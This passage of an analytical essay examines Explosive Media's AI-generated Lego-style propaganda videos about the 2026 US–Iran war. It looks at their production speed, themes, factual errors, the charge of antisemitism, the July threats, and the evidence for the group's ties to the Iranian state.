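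A team that has to finish a video in 24 hours can't wait long for approval, which suggests that officials don't review each video line by line. In *The Mullahs' Lean Mean Meme Machine*, valentprojects argued that Iran has allowed production houses with young staff to work at arm's length and with wide creative freedom. As evidence, it cited, partly as a joke, a video that calls Trump a "BJ Queen", which it was "pretty confident" no cleric had approved.

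### The ceasefire video of 7 April

The video about the April ceasefire is a good test of these claims because the news broke at a known time. Wired reported that members of the group were finishing a video minutes after Trump dropped his threats and announced the truce.

They posted it on X with a caption that included the lines "Trump surrendered. IRAN WON" and "TACO will always remain TACO". TACO is short for the American taunt "Trump always chickens out". The Standard's *Lego style memes troll Trump after fragile US Iran truce* (2026) describes the main scenes. A toy Trump huddles with Arab leaders and throws a chair at American military figures. Iranian generals press a red button labelled "Back to the Stone Age", and destruction spreads across the Middle East.

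If the video took about the usual 24 hours, the team must have started on Monday 6 April or earlier and made nearly all of it before the ceasefire. The scenes fit that timing. The button is a reply to Trump's threat to bomb Iran back to the "Stone Age", which he had made before the deal. Nothing in the scene with the Arab leaders or the chair depends on a truce either. The caption does, but the team could have written it in a minute. They could also have generated a new closing shot in the time it takes to make a few short clips.

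The group was most likely already making a video about the threats and turned it into a victory video when the news came. If Trump had carried out his threat that night, the group could still have used nearly all of it, since a film of Iranian generals hitting back would have suited that outcome even better. It was also reasonable to have a claim that Trump had chickened out ready, because the taunt was already well known. Someone in the government could have tipped the group off about the talks, but nothing in the video as described would have required a tip-off.

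This reasoning depends heavily on Wired's timing. The Standard and the Associated Press report in Fortune establish only that the post followed the announcement. If the video went up a day later, ten people could have made it all from scratch. The Standard also mentions another clip, in which a Trump with a huge yellow head and a burning backside holds a sign reading "VICTORY! I am a loser." That joke does depend on how the crisis ended, but it is a single gag that someone could make in a fraction of the time.

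### Why toy figures

The group says it uses the style because Lego is "a world language" (Salon, 2026). This is a good reason, because people in most countries recognise the toy, and many have seen *The Lego Movie* or one of its spin-offs, so they already know how a comic scene with these figures is supposed to work. The Danish company that makes Lego is not involved in the videos.

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told Axios that immediately recognisable images can reach people with no interest in politics, who would otherwise scroll past anything about the war.

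The style also suits the technology, although the group doesn't seem to have given this as a reason for choosing it. Video generators work in short clips, and a realistic human character tends to change slightly from one clip to the next, with a different nose or an extra button on the jacket. A Lego figure is easier to keep consistent because its head is a cylinder with a printed face, its hands are simple grips without fingers, and its proportions are the same as every other figure's. A swoop of yellow hair and a long red tie are enough for viewers to recognize Trump. Stiff, jerky movement that would spoil a fake recording of a person also looks normal in a toy.

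The makers also don't need a convincing likeness when the characters are toys. Viewers will accept a plastic Hegseth who looks only roughly like the defense secretary, because a real Lego figure of him would be no more accurate.

The Lego style also makes violence look milder, because the explosions and wrecked buildings are made of bricks and there is no blood. Daniel Butler, a political scientist whom Tabriz quotes, thinks the toys make suffering "less graphic" and "more shareable". Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told the Wall Street Journal that a familiar look lowers people's guard just as the political message arrives. Both ideas are plausible, but they are expert opinions, not results from tests on viewers.

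The White House videos get a similar effect by filming from too far away to show anyone dying. The Lego-style ones can show victims from much closer. The early film about Minab shows a child's backpack in the rubble and an officer weeping, and people who would never share a photograph of that scene might share the animation. After YouTube banned the channel, a spokesperson for the makers defended the videos to Al Jazeera by arguing that brick animations are not inherently violent.

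One worry is that Lego-style videos attract children. RRM Canada thinks it likely that many Canadians under 16 came across them. Iran's Mehr News Agency seemed pleased about the videos' appeal to children, and wrote that "the innocent world of children" had become "an arena for a battle of narratives".

The videos rely on storytelling as well as their toy look. Marc Owen Jones, a professor at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Al Jazeera that they were well thought out, full of detail and built around a real story, which he found lacking in American propaganda that relied on film clips. Anyone with the same tools can generate a plastic Trump, but writing a two-minute story around him is harder, and the group has had to get that right every time.

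### Makers who took up the format

Because the tools are widely available, other people soon made Lego-style videos too. Iranian accounts such as PersiaBoi and Southern Punk produced some, as did the American satirist Drew Ponder. In Pakistan, the media outlet Nukta made one ahead of the Islamabad talks in April. The Press Project reported that a Greek group that wants to close the US base at Souda Bay in Crete had also begun making similar videos. Asked about such imitators, Explosive Media said it loved all of them "very much."

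The style has spread, so it is easy to credit a video to the wrong people. In July the New York Post identified Mahdi Hemmat, a nurse from Milwaukee, as the author of viral Lego-style videos that glorify Iran, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026). Hemmat calls himself a "Lego journalist", and his videos include one about Senator Lindsey Graham and scenes of the White House on fire. None of this shows that he made Explosive Media's videos, which began months earlier and which its members say they make inside Iran. The NEWSru.co.il headline could still leave readers thinking that he did, as could the headline of mako's *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026), which announces that the person behind Iran's Lego propaganda has been revealed.

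Opponents of the Iranian government have also used the style. Tabriz describes a video in which toy versions of Mojtaba Khamenei and Ghalibaf enter a tunnel of horrors, and then the people drag them off and force them to flee.

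## What the Lego-style videos say to American viewers

The best-known Lego-style videos are in English, and most cast Trump and Netanyahu as the villains. 404 Media summed up their themes as "Epstein, Netanyahu, and blood". The tone varied much more than the themes. In March the videos were mostly about revenge and ridicule. Around the start of May Explosive Media appealed for peace, and by July it was menacing Americans by name.

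### Four videos from March to May

In the early film about the Minab school, Trump gets angry while going through the Epstein file with Netanyahu and the devil, and presses the button that launches a missile with an American flag on it. Tikvah's *Anti-Semitism as Information Warfare* (2026) notes that the devil is drinking from a gold chalice. After the strike, an Iranian soldier picks up a child's backpack from the rubble and launches missiles in return. Iranian state media aired the film as "Narrative of Victory", according to We Got This Covered's *Iran just used Lego to go after Donald Trump, and it's jaw-dropping*.

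Viewers see Trump read the file, lose his temper and start shooting, which clearly suggests that he attacked Iran to bury the Epstein scandal. That theory was already popular in the West. ADL (2026), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, recorded extremists, anti-war activists and anti-Israel groups all adopting it as soon as the strikes began. The same people and groups also claimed that Americans were dying for Israel's benefit.

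The film is based on a real event, an American missile strike on the school. But the toy Trump attacks a classroom on purpose, whereas the UN mission found that the attack was indiscriminate and based on badly checked intelligence. There is also no good evidence for the Epstein motive.

The "L.O.S.E.R." rap, circulating by late March, has much less plot. A sweating Trump faces questions about the Epstein files and gets lost in a maze patterned like the Iranian flag. The video mocks his slogan by changing "Make America Great Again" to "Make Israel Great Again", and accuses him of betraying his own voters. Some of them were already making that complaint about the war.

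"One Vengeance for All", released on 29 March, shows missiles dedicated to victims of the United States, including Native Americans, the prisoners American guards abused at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down that airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. At the end of the video, statues of Trump and Netanyahu collapse. In an analysis for the NUS Middle East Institute, Sima Aghazadeh describes what seems to be the same clip, in which another missile reads "For Hiroshima" while Trump fidgets in a war room. Aghazadeh calls this "ethical bookkeeping", because each strike appears to settle an old debt. Some of these debts, such as Abu Ghraib, may also shame Americans who have never thought much about Iran.

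The Russian state broadcaster RT shared a similar AI-generated video, in which victims of American power look up at the sky. 404 Media lists a Native American, a boy in Hiroshima, a schoolgirl in Minab and a little girl in front of the temple on Epstein's island. The last figure is Qasem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's military operations abroad until the US assassinated him in 2020. The sequence presents him as being as innocent as the children shown before him. Sarah B. Rogers, a US under secretary of state, called the ideology behind the video "resentment-driven" and obsessed with cathartic violence.

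A month later, on 2 May, the group posted a gentler video. The singer tells Americans, "It's not you, America. It's the ones who lead you," and the chorus ends, "From Tehran to DC, we're screaming for peace." He speaks kindly of working people who struggle to make ends meet and of students marching in protest. The video shows Iranians queuing for food and cowering from bombs, and scenes of daily life in the United States.

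Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, printed much of the lyrics. It also described a video from two days earlier, which mentioned both the human toll of sanctions and the 1953 coup in which the CIA helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. In that video's song, Iranians and Americans are "both just the victims of a ruling class". Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US foreign policy, thought everything in the May video was meant "to appeal to disillusioned Americans".

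These lyrics are slightly odd for a team that has the Iranian government as a customer, because an Iranian who heard about a ruling class, or about leaders "ringing the funeral bell", could easily think of his own rulers. But the verses blame only American politicians, whom the singer accuses of "making billions on bombs". The timing also suited the Iranian government. A ceasefire was nominally in force, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and pressure from tired American voters was one of the few things that might have ended the blockade.

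### Taking sides in American quarrels

Viewers need to follow American politics closely to understand many of the jokes. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) describes references to the bruising on Trump's right hand, which had started rumours about his health, to infighting among his supporters and to Hegseth's confirmation hearing. One video shows Hegseth as a vomiting drunk with crusader tattoos. Another shows George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, under a policeman's boot. The accompanying line is that Iran is "standing here for everyone your system ever wronged", according to the BBC's April article about Mr Explosive, which MyJoyOnline republished.

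Abo Alasrar (2026) pointed out in *Iran's Most Potent Weapon Against Trump* that none of these arguments has anything to do with Iran. That may be an advantage. Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* argued that such material doesn't try to convince people of anything they don't already believe, "but it gives them a new ally in their fight". Viewers who already think Trump is hiding something about Epstein only have to accept that Iran is on their side.

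The makers also mostly avoid arguing with Trump. When he makes a threat, they show him as a frightened or sulking child, so that "threats become tantrums", as RTÉ's *How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons* puts it. Joking about his temper spares them from having to defend what Iran does. A proper answer to the demand to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, for example, would have to explain why Iran closed it and whom the closure was hurting.

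Marc Owen Jones says the Iranian videos tell a story, while the American ones mostly reuse film clips. That fits some of these examples better than others. The Minab film has a motive, a crime, a victim and an avenger, and a viewer could follow it with the sound off. The White House's 42-second montage shows famous faces and explosions but doesn't explain why the US is bombing anyone. But "L.O.S.E.R.", which was among the most popular videos, is closer to a string of insults than a story.

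Kelsey Atherton, chief editor at the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, told 404 Media that Iran's videos and Trump's were aimed at the same audience. Iran's were meant to get American soldiers to quit and to erode support at home, Atherton said, while Trump's were meant to convince people that what they are doing is righteous. Atherton compared the White House videos to "group-chat in-jokes" that hold a group together. Nearly everyone knows Lego, but viewers need to have played the games to get the point of a *Call of Duty* score or a *Grand Theft Auto* cheat code.

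404 Media also recalled a remark made on Iranian television after Soleimani's death in 2020. Discussing whom Iran could kill in return, the cleric Shahab Moradi complained that all of America's heroes were fictional and asked, "Are we supposed to take out Spider-Man and SpongeBob?" Six years later, the White House put SpongeBob in a video of real strikes, and Iranians were making cartoons of American leaders.

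Experts disagree about where this fluency comes from. Emma Briant, who studies propaganda, told the BBC that AI tools learn largely from Western data, which makes them well suited to producing "culturally appropriate" content for the West. She thinks authoritarian governments used to lack this ability. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS gives more credit to Iranian institutions that have studied American audiences for decades.

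Both explanations are probably right, for different parts of the work. A music generator can make a convincing hip-hop beat and a chatbot can find the rhymes, but somebody still has to notice that Americans are arguing about a bruise on the president's hand.

### "Death to America" and the older themes

Crowds at official rallies in Iran have chanted "Death to America" since the 1979 revolution, and Americans who hear the chant tend to assume it includes them. The singer in the May video reassures them, "I don't hate the Americans who are living in fear". The enemy in these songs is "the system", a term many Americans on the left and the right also use for what angers them.

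The videos' tone is new, but Iran had already distinguished between the American people and their government. Ali Khamenei said in 2019 that "Death to America" meant death to Trump and the officials around him, and that Iran had no quarrel with the American people. Few Americans listen to ayatollahs' speeches, so a rap chorus had a much better chance of reaching them.

Other themes also go back years. Kantz Feder (2026) concluded in *The Offline Origins of Iranian 'Slopaganda'* that the videos are "more continuity than rupture". She traced several of their themes to conferences that Nader Talebzadeh, an Iranian media personality with links to the Revolutionary Guards, developed with the Russian ultranationalist Aleksandr Dugin. The organizers invited Western activists and writers from the far right and the radical left, and used racial tension and police brutality in the US to encourage distrust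 of American institutions. A 2018 meeting in Mashhad covered anti-colonial resistance, "satanism" and supposed Zionist control of American foreign policy, media and finance.

The overlap, though striking, doesn't show that Explosive Media learned its themes at the Mashhad conference. If its members really are 19 to 25, they were about 11 to 17 when it took place. They could have picked up most of these themes from American social media, where Epstein, police violence and Israel's influence are common subjects.

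### Green and red

Many of the videos use a lot of green and red. Most Western viewers who notice the colours probably take them for those of the Iranian flag. The group told Al Jazeera that they follow Shia tradition, in which green stands for Husayn ibn Ali's fight for justice and red for the oppressor.

Husayn, a grandson of the Prophet Muhammad, refused to pledge allegiance to the caliph Yazid in 680 and died at Karbala, in what is now Iraq, when a much larger army surrounded his small band of companions. Shia Muslims mourn him every year. In the Iranian passion plays that re-enact the battle, Husayn's side traditionally wears green and his enemies red. Husayn appears in several of the group's videos, and Mr Explosive had a green-feathered helmet associated with Husayn on the desk during the BBC interview.

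For viewers who know the story, the colours change what a scene means. A green Iranian commander facing a red Trump isn't just one side in a war between two countries. He is in Husayn's position, outnumbered and in the right, and even his death would count as a moral victory. Americans can follow the same scene as a story about an underdog, so the makers don't need to explain any of this. (Red also stands for the blood of martyrs in Iran, so not every red object belongs to a villain.)

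### False scenes and missing ones

The clearest factual error is in a video that shows Iranian forces capturing an American airman whose fighter jet went down over Iran. US special forces rescued him from a remote, mountainous area on 4 April, and American officials told the BBC that he was receiving treatment in Kuwait.

When the BBC put this to Mr Explosive, he said that there had possibly been "no lost pilot" and no rescue, and that the Americans' real aim was to steal uranium. His answer does little to defend the video, because Iran can't have captured the pilot if there wasn't one. He then said that only 13% of what Trump says is based on facts.

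At least one American influencer believed the uranium story. She told her TikTok viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had broken the news about the mission. The group's speed may have helped its reputation, because it is easy to mistake being early for being well informed. According to the BBC, one video about the ceasefire came out before any official announcement, although Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) reports that the team was still finishing its ceasefire video minutes after Trump spoke.

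The videos also exaggerate the damage Iran has done. Some show Iranian missiles destroying specific power stations, airports and industrial sites in the Gulf, most of which had suffered only limited damage by mid-April. These scenes could mislead people more than the depictions of the devil, which nobody takes for reporting. A viewer may well assume that a video shows a recognisable airport because something happened there.

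In the interview, though not in a video, Mr Explosive also wrongly dismissed the protests that Iran crushed in January as a "coup" that Trump had paid for. Foreign money would not explain why the security forces killed children. HRANA, a US-based human rights news agency, puts the death toll at 7,000 or more civilians, over twice the official figure.

The videos leave these deaths out. "We don't see minifigures mowed down by regime security forces," Abo Alasrar wrote. She also mentions that the authorities have arrested as many as 6,500 people during the war for alleged treason or spying, a figure from Iran's police chief. The May video is especially hard to watch with this in mind, because the singer praises students in America who march against their government.

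Her best example is the Iranian singer Shervin Hajipour. In 2022 he set protesters' words to music in "Baraye", which won a Grammy. The authorities arrested him, and a court sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and ordered him to write a song about American crimes. The authorities pardoned him in 2024. Explosive Media's members may be sincere, but they make their songs about American crimes in a country where a court has ordered a singer to write one as punishment.

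"One Vengeance for All" commemorates Flight 655, but the series has no missile for Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down near Tehran in January 2020. The 176 people who died were mostly Iranians and Canadians, and Iran denied responsibility for three days. Aghazadeh includes this flight, torture and the murder of Iranian citizens in the record that the videos hide. She adds that some Iranians could watch the same clip with pride, while others could see it as a cynical cover for what they have suffered.

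### The charge of antisemitism

Explosive Media has depicted Netanyahu drinking blood. The image resembles the blood libel, the medieval lie that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood. The Minab film shows a devil beside Netanyahu, another common antisemitic image. The Tikvah essay treats that film as part of an effort to turn Americans against Jews. Kantz Feder describes a March video that combines Epstein with the destruction of Baal, an ancient god who here represents moral decay. A month earlier, state-organised rallies in Iran had featured burning effigies of Baal with a Star of David.

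When the BBC asked Mr Explosive why Epstein appears so often in the videos, he said that Iran was confronting "those who associate themselves with cannibals". He was referring to a theory about the Epstein files that no credible evidence supports.

Atherton saw in the videos "a cartoonish antisemitism" that turns Trump and Netanyahu's ordinary hawkishness into something supernatural. The idea that a Jewish leader secretly controls the American president is very old, and ADL's *The Islamic Republic of Iran's Embassy Accounts Post Hitler Comparisons* (2026) found it in several posts by Iranian diplomats. "Make Israel Great Again" comes fairly close to this idea.

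The group denies the charge. "Our videos are not antisemitic; our videos are anti-Zionist," Mr Explosive told the BBC. He said the blood represented the "atrocities" Netanyahu had committed.

Some of the examples fit his explanation. Many Americans, including people who voted for Trump, think he put Israel's interests first, and saying so isn't antisemitic in itself. Iranian officials have called the United States the "Great Satan" for decades, so the devil might well have appeared beside Trump even without Netanyahu there. Blood is also a stock image in war cartoons, and another Iranian AI video shows Trump drowning in a river of it.

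But the image of Netanyahu, a Jewish leader, drinking blood is much harder to explain away. The makers may never have heard of the blood libel, though that seems unlikely given how well they know American culture. Many viewers will recognise it whatever the makers intended. The videos could have accused Netanyahu of atrocities in many other ways.

### The threats of July

Iran held Ali Khamenei's funeral from 4 to 9 July, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Some of his supporters brought to the funeral a hit list naming Trump, Loomer and the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, as Sam J. (2026) reported in *Khamenei Dregs Openly Threaten to Murder Trump, Ben Shapiro, Laura Loomer*, a post on the partisan right-wing site Twitchy. All three appeared in Lego-style videos or images within about a week.

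One video circulating by 14 July is about revenge on Trump. Missiles fly past a figure who resembles Mojtaba Khamenei, and Trump, wearing a nappy over his suit, runs from parachuting Iranian soldiers. In another scene he is in pink pyjamas while an Iranian watches him through his window. Al Bawaba's *Trump is BJ queen, wears baby diaper* (2026) took this to mean that Iranians can get close to him despite his security. The humour is the same as in April, but the window scene is also a threat.

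Senator Lindsey Graham, a prominent supporter of the war, died on the night of 11 July. Explosive Media published a video about it the next day. In the video, a cloaked figure frightens Graham at home, and he collapses with what looks like a heart attack. An ambulance takes him away, and a medic ticks "Lindsey" off a checklist where the next name is "Laura". The caption on Telegram ended with a smiley and the question "Who's next?", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*.

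The newspaper treated the video as a claim that the Iranian government had killed Graham. The video is more of a strong hint, since the cloaked figure could be an assassin or Death. The group seems to have had no inside knowledge. Its caption began "SUDDEN ILLNESS", which echoes the "brief and sudden illness" in the public statement from Graham's office. A team that can make a video in a day had time to work from that statement.

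The medical findings point to a natural death. Graham was 71, and the District of Columbia's medical examiner found in a preliminary report that he had died of an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner layer of the body's main artery, caused by hardened arteries, according to Fortune (2026). The death certificate had to wait for toxicology and microscopic tests, according to Ynetnews. FBI agents went to his home in Washington but had found no sign of foul play by 14 July, according to TMZ's *Lindsey Graham's Death* (2026). Nothing in these findings suggests that Iran was involved.

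After X took the video down, the group wrote on Telegram that this wouldn't "bring Lindsey back to life". Loomer said she believed the checklist was a death threat against her. She also pointed to a later video, "Bullseye Loomer", and blamed the Revolutionary Guards for both, though her accusation doesn't establish who ordered them. On Monday 13 July the group threatened four more people and made a Lego figure of each: Shapiro, the broadcaster Mark Levin, the Republican donor Miriam Adelson and the Florida congressman Randy Fine.

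All four are Jewish, and so is Loomer. They are also among the best-known supporters of Israel in American politics, and the group treated Graham, who was a Baptist, the same way. The choice of targets therefore doesn't settle whether the group is antisemitic or, as it maintains, only anti-Zionist. But the choice is hard to reconcile with the May video, in which the singer sent his love to American citizens "from coast to coast".

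The earlier videos were violent too, but they showed missiles aimed at bases, statues and heads of government, while Shapiro, Levin and Loomer hold no office and command no troops. They had some reason to worry, because a person whose name comes next on a checklist can't easily tell whether it is a joke, and in 2022 the US Justice Department charged a member of the Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser. There is no public evidence that anyone connected with the videos was planning an attack.

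## Whether the video makers are independent or tied to the Iranian state

The July threats would be far more serious if a government had ordered them than if a few students had thought them up. News reports often leave this unclear because they say little more than that the makers are "Iran-linked", which could mean anything from a salary to a repost. Both Combs (2026), *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*, and NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them* use the phrase.

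### Five kinds of tie

A government can have at least five kinds of tie to someone who makes videos. From the closest to the loosest, they are:

- Ownership: a state body runs the maker and employs the staff.
- Direction: officials decide what the maker produces, or approve it before it comes out.
- Commission: officials pay for particular pieces of work.
- Permission: the maker needs the state's consent to work, and has it.
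- Promotion: state accounts repost or praise the finished work.

Evidence of a loose tie to the state doesn't establish a closer one. Iranian embassies have shared clips by the German comedian Snicklink, and nobody takes him for an Iranian agent. One kind of tie can also exist without another. A state can promote someone abroad who never needed its permission, or own a studio without directing its staff. Commission and direction are the hardest to separate, because a customer who orders a film usually has some say over its content.

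### What Explosive Media has said about itself

Around the start of April, a representative told The New Yorker that the group was "totally independent", with "no government. No military. No state TV," according to Word In Black (2026). He wanted to stay anonymous because he feared the videos' success would make the team a target for the US government. Around 8 April, the group told the Associated Press that it had no funding.

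The BBC released its interview within days, and Kaur's *We Spoke To The Man Making Viral Lego-Style AI Videos For Iran* reprinted the broadcaster's account of it. Mr Explosive first denied working for the government. After some back-and-forth, he conceded that it was a "customer", which he had never confirmed publicly before, and said it was "honourable to work for the homeland". His denial contradicted earlier Instagram messages in which he had told the same journalists that Iranian officials had directly commissioned his operation for multiple projects.

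The admission deserves more weight than the denials because it was against the group's interest. Foreign viewers are more likely to trust a few students than a government contractor. He may have been boasting, since people in his circles are presumably proud to have official customers, but he made the claim twice, the second time reluctantly.

The statements are just about compatible if officials paid for other projects, the team made its Lego-style videos for nothing, and "no funding" referred only to those videos. But "no government" is a strange way to describe a company that has the government as a customer. The simplest explanation is that the early statements were untrue.

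The group has since mentioned other sources of money. RRM Canada found that it presented itself as an independent outlet that needed cryptocurrency donations from its audience. On 30 November CGTN, China's state-run English-language channel, promoted an interview in which Mr Explosive again said that the group was independent and not run by the government. He said it earned money by selling and licensing its music, according to the Persian-language site Gooya News (2026). He also claimed that a member of the US military was giving it part of his monthly pay.

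Nobody can check that last claim without a name, and it fits suspiciously well with the group's message that ordinary Americans are on its side. The rest is believable enough. A group can sell songs, take donations and work for the government at the same time. Still, in less than eight months the group went from saying it had no funding to claiming several kinds of income.

### A customer but not an owner

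According to RTÉ, the spokesman said in the BBC interview that the group was editorially independent even though the government was a customer. This and his later comments to CGTN amount to a claim that the government buys some of the group's work, as a ministry might from an advertising agency, but doesn't run the group or choose what it says.

An independent studio can work for a government, and many studios have ministries as clients. But it is unclear from the public accounts of the interviews which projects Iranian officials ordered, when they ordered them or how much they paid. The English videos could be entirely the group's own idea if the work for officials consisted of Farsi clips in 2025. If officials ordered the English videos, they were acting more like a film's producers.

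The share of the video makers' income that comes from officials also matters. If officials supplied most of it, they would hardly need to give orders, because ten people who want the next contract can guess what the customer would like.

A public disagreement with the government would be good evidence of editorial independence. In July a Greek activist asked the group what it disliked about the current Iranian government, in a friendly interview published as The Press Project's *Iran's Lego team* (2026). The group replied, "We don't discuss our country's internal criticisms with foreign audiences." With this answer the group almost concedes that it has some criticisms, but the answer is weak evidence either way. A team taking orders from officials would avoid the question, and so would an independent one that feared arrest or thought it disloyal to complain to foreigners during a war.

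### What internet access shows

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told McNeil that anyone in Iran with the bandwidth to make and upload such videos is "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". Her argument depends on the authorities controlling who can get a good connection.

The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima supports this. It reports that only selected, pro-government people and companies had been allowed online since the blackout at the start of the war.

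The argument has a gap, because some Iranians use smuggled satellite terminals, which are illegal. If a two-minute video takes about 1,000 clips, and each is around five megabytes (a rough guess), the team has to download five gigabytes, which a satellite terminal could do in under an hour. Some of the team could also live abroad, although the group told McNeil that it produces and uploads its work inside Iran.

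But this group is unlikely to have used a satellite terminal. It has been publishing for months and giving interviews to foreign media, which would have been reckless over an illegal connection while Iran was arresting thousands of people for alleged treason or spying.

Mr Explosive told the BBC that he was using "journalist internet" granted by the government, which is direct evidence of permission and stronger than any inference from bandwidth. RTÉ also argued that Iran would have shut the group down by now if it lacked the government's support.

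Permission to get online doesn't tell us much about who chooses the content. Foreign correspondents in Tehran presumably needed official consent too, and that isn't taken as evidence that Iran commissions their articles. Alimardani's phrase "unofficially cooperating" is also very broad, and could describe either a ministry's secret contractor or someone who uses a relative's working internet connection.

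McNeil reports that the videos' sophistication also points to ties with government offices. This is less convincing than the argument about access, because Americans such as Drew Ponder have made Lego-style videos without any known help from Tehran.

### How quickly state media shared the videos

RRM Canada found that Russian and Iranian state-controlled accounts, including RT and Iran Radio PS, boosted the first English Lego-style video within 12 hours of its release on 7 March. That speed may look suspicious, because the group's earlier clips had attracted few viewers.

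Someone may have tipped off Iranian state journalists, but they could also have been following the group's pro-government Telegram channel, which had been running for more than eight months. A cartoon ridiculing Trump was also an easy choice for them in the first week or so of a war. RT shared the video in the same 12 hours, yet nobody has suggested that Russia owns Explosive Media.

Other parts of the Iranian state have since helped. Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, reposted Lego-style videos on Telegram, according to a Forbes report summarised by Metodo Viral. The foreign ministry's spokesman and Press TV have also publicly supported the group.

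All of this is promotion, which shows that officials liked the videos and saw no need to keep their distance from the makers. A government that secretly ran the group might have been more careful, although this one has always been open about its media operations. The group didn't depend on the promotion for its audience, since RRM Canada traced less than 5% of the March views it counted to accounts in Iran or Russia.

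### The possible link to Saeed Jalili

RRM Canada makes the most detailed case for a closer tie to the state, concluding that Explosive Media is "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili. Jalili, a former nuclear negotiator who lost the 2024 presidential election, represents the Supreme Leader on the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's defence and foreign policy.

RRM Canada links the group to Jalili through the presenter of its Farsi videos. It matched him to the Instagram user credited on the Lego-style video of 17 March because the two look very alike. That user had worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 campaign and kept appearing on his official channels afterwards. RRM Canada says he appeared on Jalili's Telegram account in June 2025 and told subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. The unit thinks Jalili or his associates probably agreed to this.

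The weakest step is perhaps the resemblance. Two photographs of similar-looking men wouldn't be enough, but the credit on the group's own video helps.

The Telegram post would be the best evidence, because it is the only time Jalili's own operation appears to have promoted the group. But the endnotes in RRM Canada's published PDF cite two posts for it, dated 22 December 2024 and 15 January 2025. The group's Telegram and Instagram accounts opened on 25 June 2025, so neither post could have sent anyone to them. The endnotes may contain the wrong links. The group may also have been active elsewhere before June, since the BBC dates its first videos to early 2025, but the December post would still be too early.

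Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that someone in the group had worked for Jalili and that Jalili's people had given the group some free publicity, which is much less than control. Young people who work on a campaign often start a media company afterwards, and not all of them take orders from the losing candidate. RRM Canada also states its case more strongly in the opening lines of its report, where it says it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state.

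The report is still the best public evidence of a personal connection between Explosive Media and someone near the top of the Iranian state. In April the members described themselves as "just a group of friends", which seems incomplete given the report.

### The state institute and the early film

The film about the Minab school is a different case. Like bne IntelliNews, AFP's *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel* (2026) and Adnkronos' *Iran, Tehran's 'Lego' propaganda, video shows Trump and Netanyahu with the devil* (2026) credit it to the state-run institute Revayat-e Fath. If they are right, the state openly owned the film's maker.

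However, other people credit Explosive Media with what seems to be the same film. RRM Canada's report includes a screenshot of a TikTok post by the British channel GB News and calls the clip an Explosive Media video, but the screenshot includes text attributing the clip's release to "Iran state TV". Metodo Viral reports that, according to The Jerusalem Post, some clips carried what appeared to be a Revayat-e Fath watermark.

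The institute may have ordered the film from Explosive Media and released it under its own name. The dates allow this, since the group's first Lego-style video came out on 7 March and AFP described the institute's film three days later. It would also fit what Mr Explosive said about official commissions. But it is at least as likely that people mixed up two makers whose videos look alike.

### The claim that the Revolutionary Guards run the group

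Laura Loomer directly blames the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) for Explosive Media's videos. In July The Jerusalem Post called the group "IRGC-linked" in an article's subheading. The article's two pieces of support are Loomer's accusation and the admission to the BBC that the regime was a client.

Neither is good evidence. Loomer was the target of a menacing video and had good reason to be alarmed, but nothing in the article suggests that she knows who produced it. Mr Explosive never said which part of the government was his customer. It could have been the Guards, but it could also have been a ministry, the state broadcaster or a city council.

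Some indirect evidence makes the claim more plausible. The Guards started investing in media production companies about a decade ago to make material that would appeal to a younger and more global audience, Narges Bajoghli, an expert on Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, told the Wall Street Journal. Older officials resisted this approach until the war killed many of them, and a younger generation then got "the green light". Explosive Media is the sort of company that such a policy would produce.

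But Bajoghli was describing a general policy, and her comments in the article don't identify Explosive Media as one of the companies the Guards paid for. Tasnim's reposts don't show that the Guards funded the group either, because a Guards-affiliated agency can share a video it didn't help make. RRM Canada's report, the closest public examination of the group's origins, doesn't mention the Guards. Jalili's seat on the security council doesn't make him a representative of the Guards.

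The label also has legal consequences. The US has listed the Guards as a terrorist organisation since 2019, so an American who knowingly gave money to an outlet they controlled could be committing a crime. For now the claim is best treated as unproven, but it may well be partly true, for instance if a Guards body was among the customers.

### PersiaBoi, a supporter in Wisconsin

The PersiaBoi account shows that Lego-style videos with much the same message can come from someone with no known tie to the Iranian state. In July the New York Post identified its maker as Mahdi Hemmat, an Iranian-American in Wisconsin. He had done little to hide his identity, since his Instagram handle includes his surname and he had spoken to RT about the videos in April. He had about 160,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok according to mako, or 180,000 on social media according to NEWSru.co.il.

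In the RT interview, Hemmat praised Iran's social media strategy and said that cheap content was putting billion-dollar media empires on the defensive. He talked about the Islamic Republic and "its supporters" mocking Trump, which suggests he sees himself as one of those supporters. He also said that Netanyahu and his "synagogue of Satan", an antisemitic phrase, were pulling the strings.

These are close to the themes of Explosive Media's videos. Yet neither mako nor NEWSru.co.il, which both summarise the New York Post's report, gives any evidence that Iranian officials pay Hemmat, instruct him or have ever contacted him. Alimardani's argument can't apply to him either, because he doesn't need Iran's permission to get online in Wisconsin. The interview did give him some state promotion, but from Russia. So the fact that two makers both combine Epstein, Netanyahu and a humiliated Trump doesn't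 show that the same people are directing them.

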